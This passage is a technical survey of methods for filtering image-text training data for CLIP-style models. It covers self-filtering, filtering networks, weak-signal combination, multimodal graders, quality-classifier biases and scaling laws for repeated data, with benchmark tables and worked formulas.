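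Scoring a million pairs took between 2.3 and 8.1 minutes per model on A800 processors. Combining the scores took about two minutes for the whole dataset.

### A model that filters its own data

All of these filters depend on a model that someone trained earlier on other data. They inherit its gaps, such as OpenAI's CLIP being poor at finding images of things that appeared after its training, including Covid-19 and the game Wordle. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, published in June 2026, describes a way to do without an outside scorer. The model being trained chooses its own data as it goes:

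1. Train a new CLIP model on the whole dataset for one round.
2. Score every pair with the current model and select the top 30%.
3. Add a second copy of the selected pairs to the full dataset, so that training draws them twice as often as the rest.
4. Continue training on this mixture for another round, then score all the pairs again.

Every pair stays in the dataset, and about 54% of each new mixture comes from pairs the model didn't select. Keeping these pairs matters because a half-trained model can't distinguish a mismatched pair from a correct one it hasn't learned yet. If the filter deleted both, the model would never train on the correct pair again, and its training could shift towards easy examples.

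The team tested the method on the 11.49 million image-text pairs that could still be downloaded from DataComp's smallest pool. Each model trained on about 102 million samples, with a new selection of data after each eighth of that total. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Training data | ImageNet | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0 ± 0.1% | 19.0 ± 1.1% |
| Self-filtering, top 30% doubled | 9.6 ± 0.1% | 19.2 ± 1.1% |
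| Self-filtering, top 40% doubled | 9.4 ± 0.1% | 19.5 ± 1.0% |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP, doubled | 9.8 ± 0.0% | 19.6 ± 1.1% |
| Only the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3 ± 0.2% | 17.3 ± 0.9% |

The gain on ImageNet is small but clearly larger than the variation between runs, while the gain in the average is not. When each model's highest-scoring pairs were doubled, self-filtering came close to filtering with OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained far more. A new model trained from the start on the final self-filtered mixture matched the CLIP-filtered result, with 9.9% on ImageNet and 19.7% on average. Training only on CLIP's selection did worst, probably because it meant repeating the same 3.4 million pairs about 30 times.

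A separate experiment supports the idea that better models make better filters. The team trained four models in succession, each from scratch on the 30% of pairs that the previous model ranked highest. Their average scores were 13.5%, 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6%. But a single model trained on all the data for as long as the four combined reached 18.4%, so the method keeps training one model instead of starting again.

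Self-filtering also beat training on all the data in a test with 128 million pairs, only a hundredth of DataComp's largest pool. The comparisons leave out the compute used for scoring. On the smallest pool, eight rounds of scoring add about 92 million evaluations to the 102 million training samples, although scoring a pair takes less compute than training on it. The method also relies on plain cosine similarity, so it has no protection against printed text in images or generic captions.

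### The theory of filtering with a trained model

It may seem circular to let a model trained on noisy data clean that same data. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that it can work in a simplified setting. They describe a picture $x$ and its text $\tilde x$ as

$$x=Uz+\xi,\qquad \tilde x=\tilde U\tilde z+\tilde\xi$$

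The vector $z$ holds the image's content as $r$ numbers, one for each underlying concept. The matrix $U$ turns that content into image data, $\xi$ is random noise, and the symbols with a tilde play the same roles for text. With probability $\eta$ the pair matches, meaning $\tilde z$ equals $z$. Otherwise $\tilde z$ is an independent random draw, like a caption from an unrelated page. The model estimates $U$ and $\tilde U$ from $n$ pairs, and its error is the angle between the estimated directions and the true ones.

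In this setting, training amounts to averaging the product $x\tilde x^{\top}$ over all pairs. Matched pairs pull the average towards the right answer, $U\tilde U^{\top}$. Mismatched pairs pull in random directions that cancel out in the long run, which leaves a signal only $\eta$ times as strong as in clean data. The random error in the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the error relative to the signal is

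$$\text{error without filtering}\approx\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt n}$$

Filtering starts by training a model, the teacher, on half of the pairs. The teacher scores the other half, the filter keeps pairs above a threshold, and a second model trains on those. With the best threshold, the error is at most about

$$\text{error with filtering}\lesssim\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta n}},\ \frac{r}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

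Both formulas leave out constant factors and the effects of noise and dimension that don't involve $\eta$ or $n$.

Suppose one quarter of the pairs match, so $\eta=1/4$, and there are at least two concepts. The error is about $4/\sqrt n$ without filtering and $2/\sqrt n$ with it. For a million pairs, these are 0.004 and 0.002. Reaching 0.002 without filtering would take four million pairs. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the second model trains only on the pairs that filtering keeps from half the data. If the omitted constants were equal, using only half the data would raise its error to about $2.8/\sqrt n$.

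A perfect filter, which keeps exactly the matched pairs, would also achieve the $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$ rate. When matched pairs are so rare that $\eta$ falls below roughly $1/r^2$, a filter can in theory do even better. With four concepts and one matched pair in a hundred, the error is about $100/\sqrt n$ without filtering, $10/\sqrt n$ with a perfect list of the matched pairs and $4/\sqrt n$ with the teacher's scores. Filtering by these scores also keeps mismatched pairs whose captions happen to fit, and these are useful for training even though they came from unrelated pages.

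Pareek and colleagues confirmed both rates on ten million artificial pairs, but the theory differs from a real crawl in several ways. It assumes that the encoders are linear, unlike real CLIP encoders, and that the content and noise follow simple bell curves. The result holds for the best threshold, but the theory gives no method for finding it. The dataset must also be much larger than $1/\eta^2$, or the teacher learns too little to score the pairs.

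The most limiting assumption is that a caption shares either all of its image's content or none of it. Real captions are often partly right, or match for a useless reason, such as text printed in the image. Only 3.7% of the 500 sampled LAION pairs were completely mismatched. With $\eta=0.963$, the two formulas differ by about 2%, so the theory predicts almost no benefit from filtering LAION again. But T-MARS gained six points on LAION data by removing pairs that would count as matched under the theory.

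## Training a model to recognise good data

A CLIP model trained to recognise pictures isn't necessarily good at choosing training data. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, therefore trained one specifically for choosing data. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect image-text pairs with reliable captions.
2. Train a small CLIP model, the filtering network, on those pairs.
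3. Use it to compute the cosine similarity between image and text for every pair in the candidate pool.
4. Keep the top 15% and train the final model on them.

The scoring is the same as in ordinary CLIP-score filtering, and only the scorer's training data is new. The network scores each image-text pair separately, so a huge pool is easy to split across many machines.

### Why a better model can be a worse filter

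Fang and colleagues used a range of existing CLIP models to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs, then trained a new model on each filtered set. A filtering model's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the accuracy of the model trained on the data it selected. One filtering model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP filtered just as well.

The quality of the scorer's training data mattered much more. The team started with 10 million pairs from CC12M, the filtered set of web images with alt-text, and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. The scorer's own ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but once even a small share of the pairs was unfiltered, its selections were only slightly better than no filtering. A plausible reason is that training on a mismatched pair raises that pair's similarity, so the scorer learns to accept the errors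 it should reject.

Later experiments qualify both findings. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* compared checkpoints from a single training run and found that the more accurate ones also filtered better. It cites similar results from Evans and colleagues, who trained five models on data from the same source for between 250 million and 3 billion samples. More training on the same data seems to improve a model both as a classifier and as a filter. Accuracy is a misleading guide to filtering ability when models were trained on different data, as publicly available CLIP models usually were.

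A filter trained on unfiltered data can still be useful. The first of the four successive models in the self-filtering study was trained only on unfiltered data, but filtering with it gave almost half the improvement of filtering with OpenAI's CLIP.

### CLIP filters and other classifiers

Fang and colleagues also compared kinds of filter on the pool of 128 million pairs. One kind was a binary classifier, which learns to distinguish images in a good collection from images in Common Crawl. Another used M3AE, a model that reconstructs hidden parts of an image and its text, and kept the pairs that M3AE reconstructed well.

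| Filter | Good data it learned from | ImageNet | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Binary classifier, small image network | CC12M | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Binary classifier, OpenAI image vectors | CC12M | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| Binary classifier, small image network | ImageNet | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Binary classifier, OpenAI image vectors | ImageNet | 26.6% | 29.5% |
| M3AE | CC12M | 23.7% | 29.7% |
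| CLIP | CC12M | 28.9% | 33.5% |

OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, trained on 400 million pairs, gave 28.5% on ImageNet and 33.8% on average. A filter trained on about 12 million cleaner pairs can therefore match it.

The classifiers are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they use only the image and can't detect a wrong caption. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) trained another binary classifier, with the captioned collection CC2M as its good examples. Filtering the 119 million pairs they could still download with this classifier gave 28.7% on ImageNet, slightly more than the 28.2% for OpenAI's small CLIP. But the average over the 38 tests was 30.8%, compared with 32.7% for CLIP, so CLIP scoring still seems the better general choice.

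### The strongest network and its human labels

Fang and colleagues built their best network by training OpenAI's small CLIP model on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuning it on ImageNet's training photographs and two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. At DataComp's largest scale, a model trained on the data this network selected reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for DataComp's best baseline. The average over 38 tests rose only from 66.3% to 66.9%.

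Fine-tuning the filter accounts for much of the ImageNet result. At the 1.28-billion scale, the selection gave 62.4% on ImageNet without fine-tuning, slightly below the baseline's 63.1%, and 67.8% with it. The average was 55.0% without fine-tuning, already above the baseline's 53.7%, and 56.0% with it. For a medium-sized model trained on data from the largest pool, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2% but lowered the average from 61.2% to 60.9%.

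The fine-tuned filter helps a model classify photographs outside ImageNet, not just memorise ImageNet. Using ImageNet's training photographs to fine-tune the filter raised the final model's accuracy on ObjectNet, a different set of photographs, from 51.1% to 53.6%. When the team instead added the ImageNet photographs to the final model's data, ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.7%, but ObjectNet accuracy fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.9%.

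The verified captions also helped more when used to train the filter than when added to the final model's training set. A medium-sized model scored 70.6% on ImageNet when trained on all 357 million pairs plus a dataset filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. It scored 72.9% when the pairs were used only to train the filter, without the later fine-tuning. Adding them to the best filtered dataset as well made almost no difference.

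"No manual labelling" here applies only to the crawl itself. People verified the 357 million captions used in training, which would take one person more than eleven years of nonstop work at one second per caption. People also wrote COCO's captions and sorted ImageNet's photographs. The verified captions belong to Apple and aren't public, so other teams can't repeat this work from the published method alone.

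The private captions may matter less than their number suggests. Shechter and Carmon built a version of the network from public resources and tested it on their 119 million surviving pairs. Its selection gave 29.7% on ImageNet before fine-tuning and 34.2% after, while the original network's selection from the same pairs gave 36.7%. Fine-tuning therefore added 4.5 points, and the private captions, together with any other differences from the original, account for about 2.5 more.

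The benefits of better selection also carried over to BLIP-2, a model that writes text. When the team replaced OpenAI's encoder in BLIP-2 with one of the same size trained on their selection, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 48.3% on one question-answering test, from 30.0% to 31.3% on a second and from 19.1% to 21.9% on a third. OpenAI's encoder was trained on a different crawl, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

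### Learning which pairs help

A filtering network rewards a good match between image and text, which is only a stand-in for usefulness. Shechter and Carmon tried to learn usefulness directly. Their scorer gives each pair in a batch a number $s_i$, which becomes a weight $w_i$. A CLIP model then takes one training step in which heavier pairs count more. In simplified form:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \theta_+=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

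Here $\theta$ is the CLIP model's parameters, $\ell_i$ is its loss on pair $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The updated model $\theta_+$ then classifies a batch of ImageNet training photographs. Because $\theta_+$ depends on the weights, differentiating the error on those photographs gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have had, and training adjusts the scorer to reduce this error. If counting a bicycle photograph more heavily would have reduced the error, its score goes up.

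On its own, this method reached 31.6% on ImageNet, compared with 34.2% for the public filtering network. It worked only when the scorer used fixed CLIP vectors, and training the scorer on raw images and text failed.

The same procedure worked better for combining existing scores. With twelve inputs, it gave the largest weight to the fine-tuned filtering network and the second largest to the new scorer. The combination reached 35.9% on ImageNet and 37.1% on average, compared with 34.4% and 36.1% for adding the scores after putting them on the same scale. Changing how often training repeated the best pairs raised ImageNet accuracy to 40.1%. All of these weights came from ImageNet's training photographs, so ImageNet is again the test that most favours the method. Adding training data from 22 of the test tasks made no significant difference.

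### Combining weak signals without labels

EcoDatum, which Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *Quality over Quantity*, combines several imperfect tests without a large set of labelled pairs. Two tests measure the image's shape and sharpness, and two assess the caption's language and how concrete it is. Another uses an object detector to count things in the picture that match phrases in the caption. The other three are CLIP scores for the original image, its mirror image and an upside-down copy. Flipping makes printed words harder for CLIP to read, so they affect the score less.

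For a cut-off $b$ and a margin $\beta$, each test votes to keep a pair that scores $b+\beta$ or above, votes to drop one that scores $b-\beta$ or below, and abstains on scores in between. A program called LabelModel then uses the pattern of votes to estimate how much weight to give each test.

Agreement can reveal accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Take three tests that always vote, make independent errors and are equally accurate on good and bad pairs. If $m_{12}$ is the share of pairs on which tests 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree, and so on, then

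$$2\times(\text{accuracy of test 1})-1=\sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

Suppose tests 1 and 2 agree on 74% of image-text pairs, tests 1 and 3 on 66%, and tests 2 and 3 on 62%. Subtracting each disagreement rate from the agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 is 0.8, which is the difference between how often test 1 is right and how often it is wrong, so test 1 must be right 90% of the time. LabelModel uses the same idea but handles more tests and allows them to abstain. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the tests make errors independently. Three of EcoDatum's eight tests use the same CLIP model, so they can agree because they share a mistake.

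EcoDatum chooses its cut-offs using a small labelled set built by software. The set treats COCO photographs with human-written captions as clean, and random DataComp pairs and pairs with swapped captions as noisy. Some of the random pairs are certainly fine, so some of the labels are wrong.

On DataComp's smallest pool, EcoDatum kept 3.5 million pairs, and a model trained on them averaged 18.2% over the 38 tests, compared with 13.2% for no filtering and 17.3% for filtering by CLIP score. T-MARS, which hides printed text before scoring, averaged 18.0%. EcoDatum's 0.2-point lead over T-MARS is too small to mean much, since repeated runs of one filter on this pool vary by about 0.3 points. Shechter and Carmon later reached 18.5% with their combined score.

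The ablations, which test the parts separately, are more informative:

| What EcoDatum used | Pairs kept | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8 million | 13.2% |
| Duplicate removal, keeping the copy with the best CLIP score | 8.8 million | 14.7% |
| The same, plus image and caption tests | 3.5 million | 15.4% |
| The same, plus image and caption tests and object detector | 3.5 million | 15.5% |
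| The same, plus image and caption tests and CLIP scores | 3.5 million | 16.8% |
| Everything | 3.5 million | 18.2% |

Duplicate removal provides almost a third of the total gain. The object detector adds only 0.1 points without the CLIP scores but 1.4 points with them. The tests may complement each other, but Xu and colleagues also chose the final dataset size by comparing benchmark results, which would tend to favour the full system.

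### Multimodal language models as graders

None of these filters can grade a whole interleaved document. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniFilter, which grades both documents and single image-text pairs. UniFilter is a small vision-language model that outputs a quality score instead of words.

To train it, they needed examples of known quality. They took real web images and asked Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to write text for them at four levels. For a photograph of a red bicycle against a wall, the captions might be:

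| Score | What Claude had to write | Possible caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Something unrelated | "A bowl of tomato soup on a table" |
| 1 | A description with major errors | "A motorcycle parked on a beach" |
| 2 | A good description with one wrong detail | "A blue bicycle leaning against a brick wall" |
| 3 | A detailed, correct description | "A red bicycle leaning against a brick wall" |

Real images matter because image generators tend to produce pictures in a few recognisable styles. To get variety, the team sorted DataComp images into 10,000 clusters and took four from each. They did the same with documents from OBELICS. This gave 40,000 captions and 40,000 documents. They then added 4,000 human-captioned photographs as further examples of the top level.

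The levels for documents cover fluency, factual errors, educational value and how well the images fit the text. They are less clear-cut than the caption levels. One published top-level example is a flowery story, containing no facts, about two figures walking towards a building marked "BLOCK". An example from the level below is about stone creatures in a galaxy where gravity works in reverse. A grader can tell these two apart without learning much about useful web pages.

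UniFilter combines the SigLIP image encoder with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. It assigned the right level to 94.8% of held-out synthetic examples. A version with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model reached 95.2%, but larger models from other families did worse, at 88.2% and 91.9%. These figures measure how well it recognises the levels of examples Claude wrote, not how well it judges real pages.

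The training tests are better evidence. The team filtered DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs, kept 30%, and trained a vision-language model on 5 billion tokens of the remaining data. The model averaged 31.3% on five question-answering tests with data selected by UniFilter, 28.7% with data selected by a filtering network, and 30.4% with the best of the quality scores from MLM-Filter, an earlier grader trained on GPT-4V's ratings. The comparison did not include an unfiltered baseline.

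UniFilter's lead also depends on how much it keeps. At 15%, its average was 28.3%, only 0.6 points ahead of the filtering network. (The paper prints 29.3%, but the five scores average 28.3%.)

For CLIP training, the filtering network remained better on ImageNet. On the 99.6 million pairs still available, its selection scored 34.4%, against 29.8% for UniFilter's top 30%. Their averages over 38 tests were almost equal, at 34.5% and 34.3%. UniFilter's selection did better on matching images with captions (27.9% to 25.9%) but much worse on recognising pet breeds (38.0% to 52.5%). The team suspects that the gap on pet breeds reflects breed names in Apple's private captions.

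#### Results on interleaved documents

The document experiments compared unfiltered documents, the 15% that UniFilter scored highest, and documents from which a filtering network had removed any image that matched no paragraph. Every model trained on 5 billion tokens of documents and the same 5 billion tokens of captioned images. Each test question came after zero, four or eight worked examples.

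| Document filter | No examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Filtering network, images only | 25.2% | 45.5% | 47.4% |
| UniFilter | 28.4% | 46.2% | 50.2% |

With eight examples, three quarters of UniFilter's lead over the filtering network comes from one test, VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. Its lead over no filtering is spread more evenly across the tests. After further training on 575,000 instructions, the UniFilter model still led the filtering-network model, averaging 38.1% on the five tests compared with 35.0%.

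Document length may explain part of the gain. The documents UniFilter selected average 3.2 images and about 1,630 text tokens, compared with 2.0 images and 840 tokens in the unfiltered set. Training on longer documents with more images gives a model more practice with the kind of input used in tests that include several worked examples. Wang and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a random sample of equally long documents, which would have shown how much of the gain came from quality.

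#### Separate grades for different faults

*Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) grades the answers in instruction data, which consists of images with questions and answers. A language model first separates each answer into visual description, inference and factual claims. A second model then gives scores from 1 to 5 for how well the description fits the image, how sound the reasoning is and how accurate the facts are.

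The method was tested on 300,000 examples, 250,000 of which contained deliberately inserted errors. A model trained on the 10,000 best examples averaged 70.2, compared with 63.8 for one trained on all 300,000. This difference is less surprising given that five sixths of the full set was corrupted.

Separate marks make it easier to see why an example failed, but an answer with no inference gets only 2 for reasoning, and one with no factual claims gets only 2 for facts. A perfect plain description therefore averages only 3, which is also the most common score among the corrupted examples. The grader checks facts only against what it learned in training, so it would probably miss the error if an answer about a photograph of a recent flood named the wrong city.

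### What "quality" means to a classifier

All of these methods assume that data resembling good examples is good data. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for text in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained classifiers to distinguish a trusted collection from ordinary web pages, kept the highest-scoring pages and trained 350-million-parameter language models on them.

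Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on a test of school science questions. But as the filters became stricter, the models' ability to predict text from the trusted collection improved at first and then declined for most collections, and for two of them the strictest filters gave worse predictions than no filtering.

The explanation lies in what the classifier measures. With $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ for how common a kind of page is in the two sets, an ideal classifier's score is

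$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 10% of the trusted collection and 5% of the web, while worked science problems make up 2% of the collection and 0.1% of the web. The classifier scores the articles 0.67 and the problems 0.95, even though the articles are five times as common in the trusted collection. It selects pages unlike the ordinary web, so it effectively filters the trusted collection too.

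Filtering a trusted collection can be useful, because the parts that look like ordinary web pages are often the worst. In one experiment, researchers used a classifier to select the top 20% of web pages, treated these as a new trusted collection and filtered again, keeping 1%. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. Because this "trusted" collection was itself filtered web text, the result shows that a second, stricter selection helped, but not that filtered web pages beat text that people have carefully curated.

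Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of quality. A clean dataset should train a model that does at least as well on the dirty data as a model trained on the dirty data itself:

$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}},D_{\text{dirty}})\le L(\theta_{\text{dirty}},D_{\text{dirty}})$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, so lower is better. The team damaged documents by shuffling their words, and the less damaged mixtures usually passed this test. Data chosen by a quality classifier didn't pass consistently. The team concludes that such a classifier mainly aligns the data with the benchmarks.

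They tested only text, but the fine-tuned filtering network fits the pattern, since its higher ImageNet accuracy came with a slightly lower average. Researchers could also run the test on image-text pairs by training one model on the selected pairs and another on the rejected pairs, then checking whether the first does better on the rejected pairs.

Text classifiers also score pages partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. The average score from one widely used classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Across three classifiers, about 5 to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a cut-off of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or lower. Some rewritten pages may have been clearer, but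 a spammer could raise a page's score in the same way.

Part of the problem comes from the language models that supply the training scores. On 100 pages, human graders using the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model. The gap is probably smaller on typical pages, because the study picked pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. A classifier that closely matches inflated training scores will also score pages too high.

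### The cost of scoring a billion pairs

The published speeds come from different hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of the computing time needed. The last column is based on the assumption that the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

| Method | Reported speed | Time for a billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One CLIP or BLIP scorer, in Wu and colleagues' tests | 2.3 to 8.1 minutes per million pairs | 38 to 135 hours |
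| CLIP score, in UniFilter's tests | 128 pairs per second | 2,170 hours |
| UniFilter | 130 pairs per second | 2,140 hours |
| EcoDatum | 12.8 million pairs in about 10 hours on eight A100s | 780 hours on eight A100s |

UniFilter and the CLIP score ran at nearly the same speed in one comparison, but the CLIP score ran at least 16 times faster in Wu and colleagues' tests. UniFilter should need more computation per pair, because it processes larger images than most CLIP models and adds a language model. The near tie suggests that something else, such as loading the images, limited the speed of both methods in that comparison.

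Fang and colleagues' network is a small CLIP model, so it should take about as much computation to run as any other CLIP model of its size, though they don't report a scoring speed. Training it took less than a fiftieth of the computation used to train the final CLIP models. In their tests, larger networks helped little, and combining several networks didn't help.

EcoDatum needs far more computation. Filtering the smallest pool took about 80 processor-hours, four times as long as training and testing the model afterwards. At the same rate, filtering the largest pool would take 80,000 processor-hours, about twice as long as training a model on it. Xu and colleagues write that their selection reduces computational overhead by 72%, but that is roughly the share of pairs removed. Training still takes the same amount of computation, because DataComp fixes the number of samples seen.

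Designing a filter by trial and error can be slow because it requires repeated training and testing. The AI agent that Kang and colleagues tested used information already stored with the pool, so it didn't have to score the images again. But each round of training and testing took about four hours on an H100 processor, or 40 hours for ten rounds, even on the smallest pool.

DataComp doesn't count any of this computation, which favours filters that use a lot of it. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* points out that a team could spend the same computation on longer training with all the data. Scoring needs less memory than training, though, so older processors can do it while the newest ones train the model. For text models, *MiniCPM4* (2025) used the simple classifier fastText because scoring with language models took much more computation. Many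 training runs can reuse the same scores, so a computation-heavy filter is easier to justify for a shared dataset than for a single model.

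## Choosing how much to keep for a given training budget

Training runs of different lengths can reuse the same quality scores, but they may need different thresholds. A strict filter leaves few pairs, and a long training run repeats them many times. A model may learn something about herons the first time it trains on a well-captioned photograph of one, but little more the tenth time. Eventually a mediocre pair the model has never seen is more useful than an excellent pair it has seen repeatedly.

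DataComp's rules hide this trade-off because the number of samples seen always equals the size of the pool, so a filter that keeps a tenth of the pool always leads to ten passes over the data it keeps. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) kept DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs but varied the length of training. They trained small CLIP models (ViT-B/32) on 32, 64, 128 and 640 million samples and averaged the results over the 18 of DataComp's 38 tests on which models trained at this scale do better than random guessing.

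### When a strict filter falls behind

The first comparison was between no filtering and LAION-style filtering, which keeps about 10% of the pool.

| Samples seen | Passes without a filter | Passes with the LAION-style filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 1 | 10 | Filter ahead by 7.5 points |
| About 450 million | 3.5 | 35 | Roughly equal |
| 640 million | 5 | 50 | No filter ahead |

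By the last row, the model had learned most of what it could from 12.8 million pairs, while there was still more to learn from the unfiltered pool. The filter was no worse at choosing pairs than in the first row.

This shows only that keeping a tenth of the pool is too strict at 640 million samples, not that filtering is useless at that scale. LAION's cut-off of 0.28 alone would keep about 30% of this pool, and the English-caption rule accounts for most of the remaining reduction. A milder filter would probably have stayed ahead for longer.

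Goyal and colleagues ranked the pool by CLIP score and trained models on different shares of it. With a training budget of 32 million samples, keeping the top 10% or 20% gave the best models and keeping the top 40% gave the worst. With 640 million, the order was reversed. They found a similar shift when they ranked the pool by T-MARS score.

### A scaling law for repeated data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training. Goyal and colleagues start from a common form:

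$$y=a\,n^{b}+d$$

Here $y$ is the error after $n$ samples, $a$ sets the overall scale, and $d$ is the error that would remain after unlimited training. The exponent $b$ is negative and measures how useful the data is. Doubling the number of samples multiplies the removable part of the error, $y-d$, by $2^b$, which is a reduction of 12% when $b=-0.18$ and 7% when $b=-0.10$.

The benefit of one more sample is the slope of this curve:

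$$\frac{dy}{dn}=\frac{b\,(y-d)}{n}$$

(The paper writes $y$ instead of $y-d$, which is exact only when $d$ is zero.) Because $n$ is in the denominator, each sample helps less than the one before, even if all the data is new. Repetition reduces the benefit further. On pass $k+1$, after the model has already seen the data $k$ times, the exponent becomes

$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau}$$

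The half-life $\tau$ is the number of repeats after which the data is half as useful as it was at first. Diverse data should have a longer half-life, because more is left to learn on the second and third passes.

The formula for the error after $k$ passes combines these parts:

$$y_k=d+a\,N^{b_1}\cdot 2^{\,b_2}\cdot\left(\tfrac32\right)^{b_3}\cdots\left(\tfrac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset. The second pass doubles the total number of samples seen, the third multiplies it by 3/2, and so on. Each factor after $N^{b_1}$ is the improvement from one more pass, and the factors approach 1 as the exponents shrink.

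To estimate the exponents and half-lives, the team ranked the pool by T-MARS score and took the four best tenths, each with 12.8 million pairs. They trained a separate model on each tenth for up to ten passes and fitted the formula to its ImageNet errors. The last column below, calculated from the fitted values, gives the number of repeats after which the best tenth is less useful than the first pass over the tenth in that row.

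| Part of the pool | $b$ | $\tau$ | Repeats of the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth | −0.18 | 4.36 | |
| Second tenth | −0.15 | 4.27 | 1.1 |
| Third tenth | −0.12 | 3.00 | 2.6 |
| Fourth tenth | −0.10 | 1.55 | 3.7 |

For the fourth tenth, the calculation is

$$0.18\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau}=0.10\quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\tau\log_2 1.8\approx 0.85\,\tau$$

With the fitted half-life of 4.36, $k$ is about 3.7 repeats after the first pass. On the fourth pass the best tenth has an exponent of −0.112, still stronger than −0.10, but on the fifth it weakens to −0.095. This matches the paper's statement that the best tenth becomes less useful than the fourth tenth after the fourth epoch (pass).

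The law also predicts how much repeating data reduces the overall benefit of further training. The next table shows how much of the removable error present after one pass over the best tenth remains after further training. The last column assumes an unlimited supply of new pairs of the same quality.

| Amount of training | Error left, repeating the same pairs | Error left, all new pairs |
|---|---|---|
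| 2 passes | 90% | 88% |
| 4 passes | 83% | 78% |
| 10 passes | 77% | 66% |
| 35 passes | 76% | 53% |

Training twice on the same data is nearly as good as training once on twice as much. By ten passes, repeated data is considerably worse than new data, and the next 25 passes add almost nothing. These figures are for the tenth of the data that T-MARS ranked highest. The LAION-style filter kept different pairs, so the figures don't apply to it exactly, but they show why its accuracy levelled off.

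### Combining good and mediocre data

Filters usually keep one block of pairs from the top of the ranking, so the law also has to predict what happens when a model trains on several tenths together. For $p$ tenths of equal size, the rule is

$$\hat\tau_i=p\,\tau_i,\qquad b_{\text{eff}}^{(k)}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}b_i\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\hat\tau_i}$$

where $k$ is again the number of earlier passes. The exponent of the mixture is the average of the exponents of its parts, and every half-life is multiplied by $p$.

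Suppose the budget is 128 million samples. If the filter keeps only the best 10% of the data, training makes ten passes over it, and the exponent weakens from −0.18 on the first pass to −0.043 on the tenth. If the filter keeps the best 20%, training makes five passes. The exponent starts slightly worse, at −0.165, but repetition weakens it much less, and it is still −0.120 on the fifth pass.

Half-lives grow with the size of the pool because CLIP learns by comparing image-text pairs with one another. A pool of $N$ pairs allows about $N^2$ comparisons, so doubling the pool quadruples them. Goyal and colleagues assume that data loses its usefulness as the model works through these comparisons. This assumption is doubtful if taken literally, because with their batch size of 4,096, seeing every comparison in a pool of 12.8 million pairs would take about 3,100 passes. Ten passes cover roughly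 0.3% of them.

The rule has better support from experiments. When the team let the half-life grow as other powers of $p$, the first power still fit best. Gadre and colleagues' results on random subsets are also consistent with the rule, since ten passes over a random tenth of the pool did less harm when the pool was larger. However, the larger scale also used a different image encoder.

The team separately checked the averaging of exponents by training a model on a random quarter of the top 40%, which is the same size as one grade but contains all four. The four grades' exponents average −0.1375, and the mixture's fitted exponent was −0.14. The grades' half-lives average 3.3, and the mixture's fitted half-life was 3.09.

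The law uses the separate tenths to predict which share of the pool gives the lowest ImageNet error at each training budget. Each budget determines the number of passes over the data.

| Samples seen | Best share to keep | Pairs kept | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | 10% | 12.8 million | Up to 8 |
| 100 to 350 million | 20% | 25.6 million | 4 to 14 |
| Above 350 million | 30% | 38.4 million | 9 or more |

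The boundaries at 100 and 350 million samples are predictions that fall between the budgets the team tested. In the training runs, the top 10% did best with 32 million samples and the top 30% with 640 million, as predicted. Predictions for the average of 18 tests followed the same pattern.

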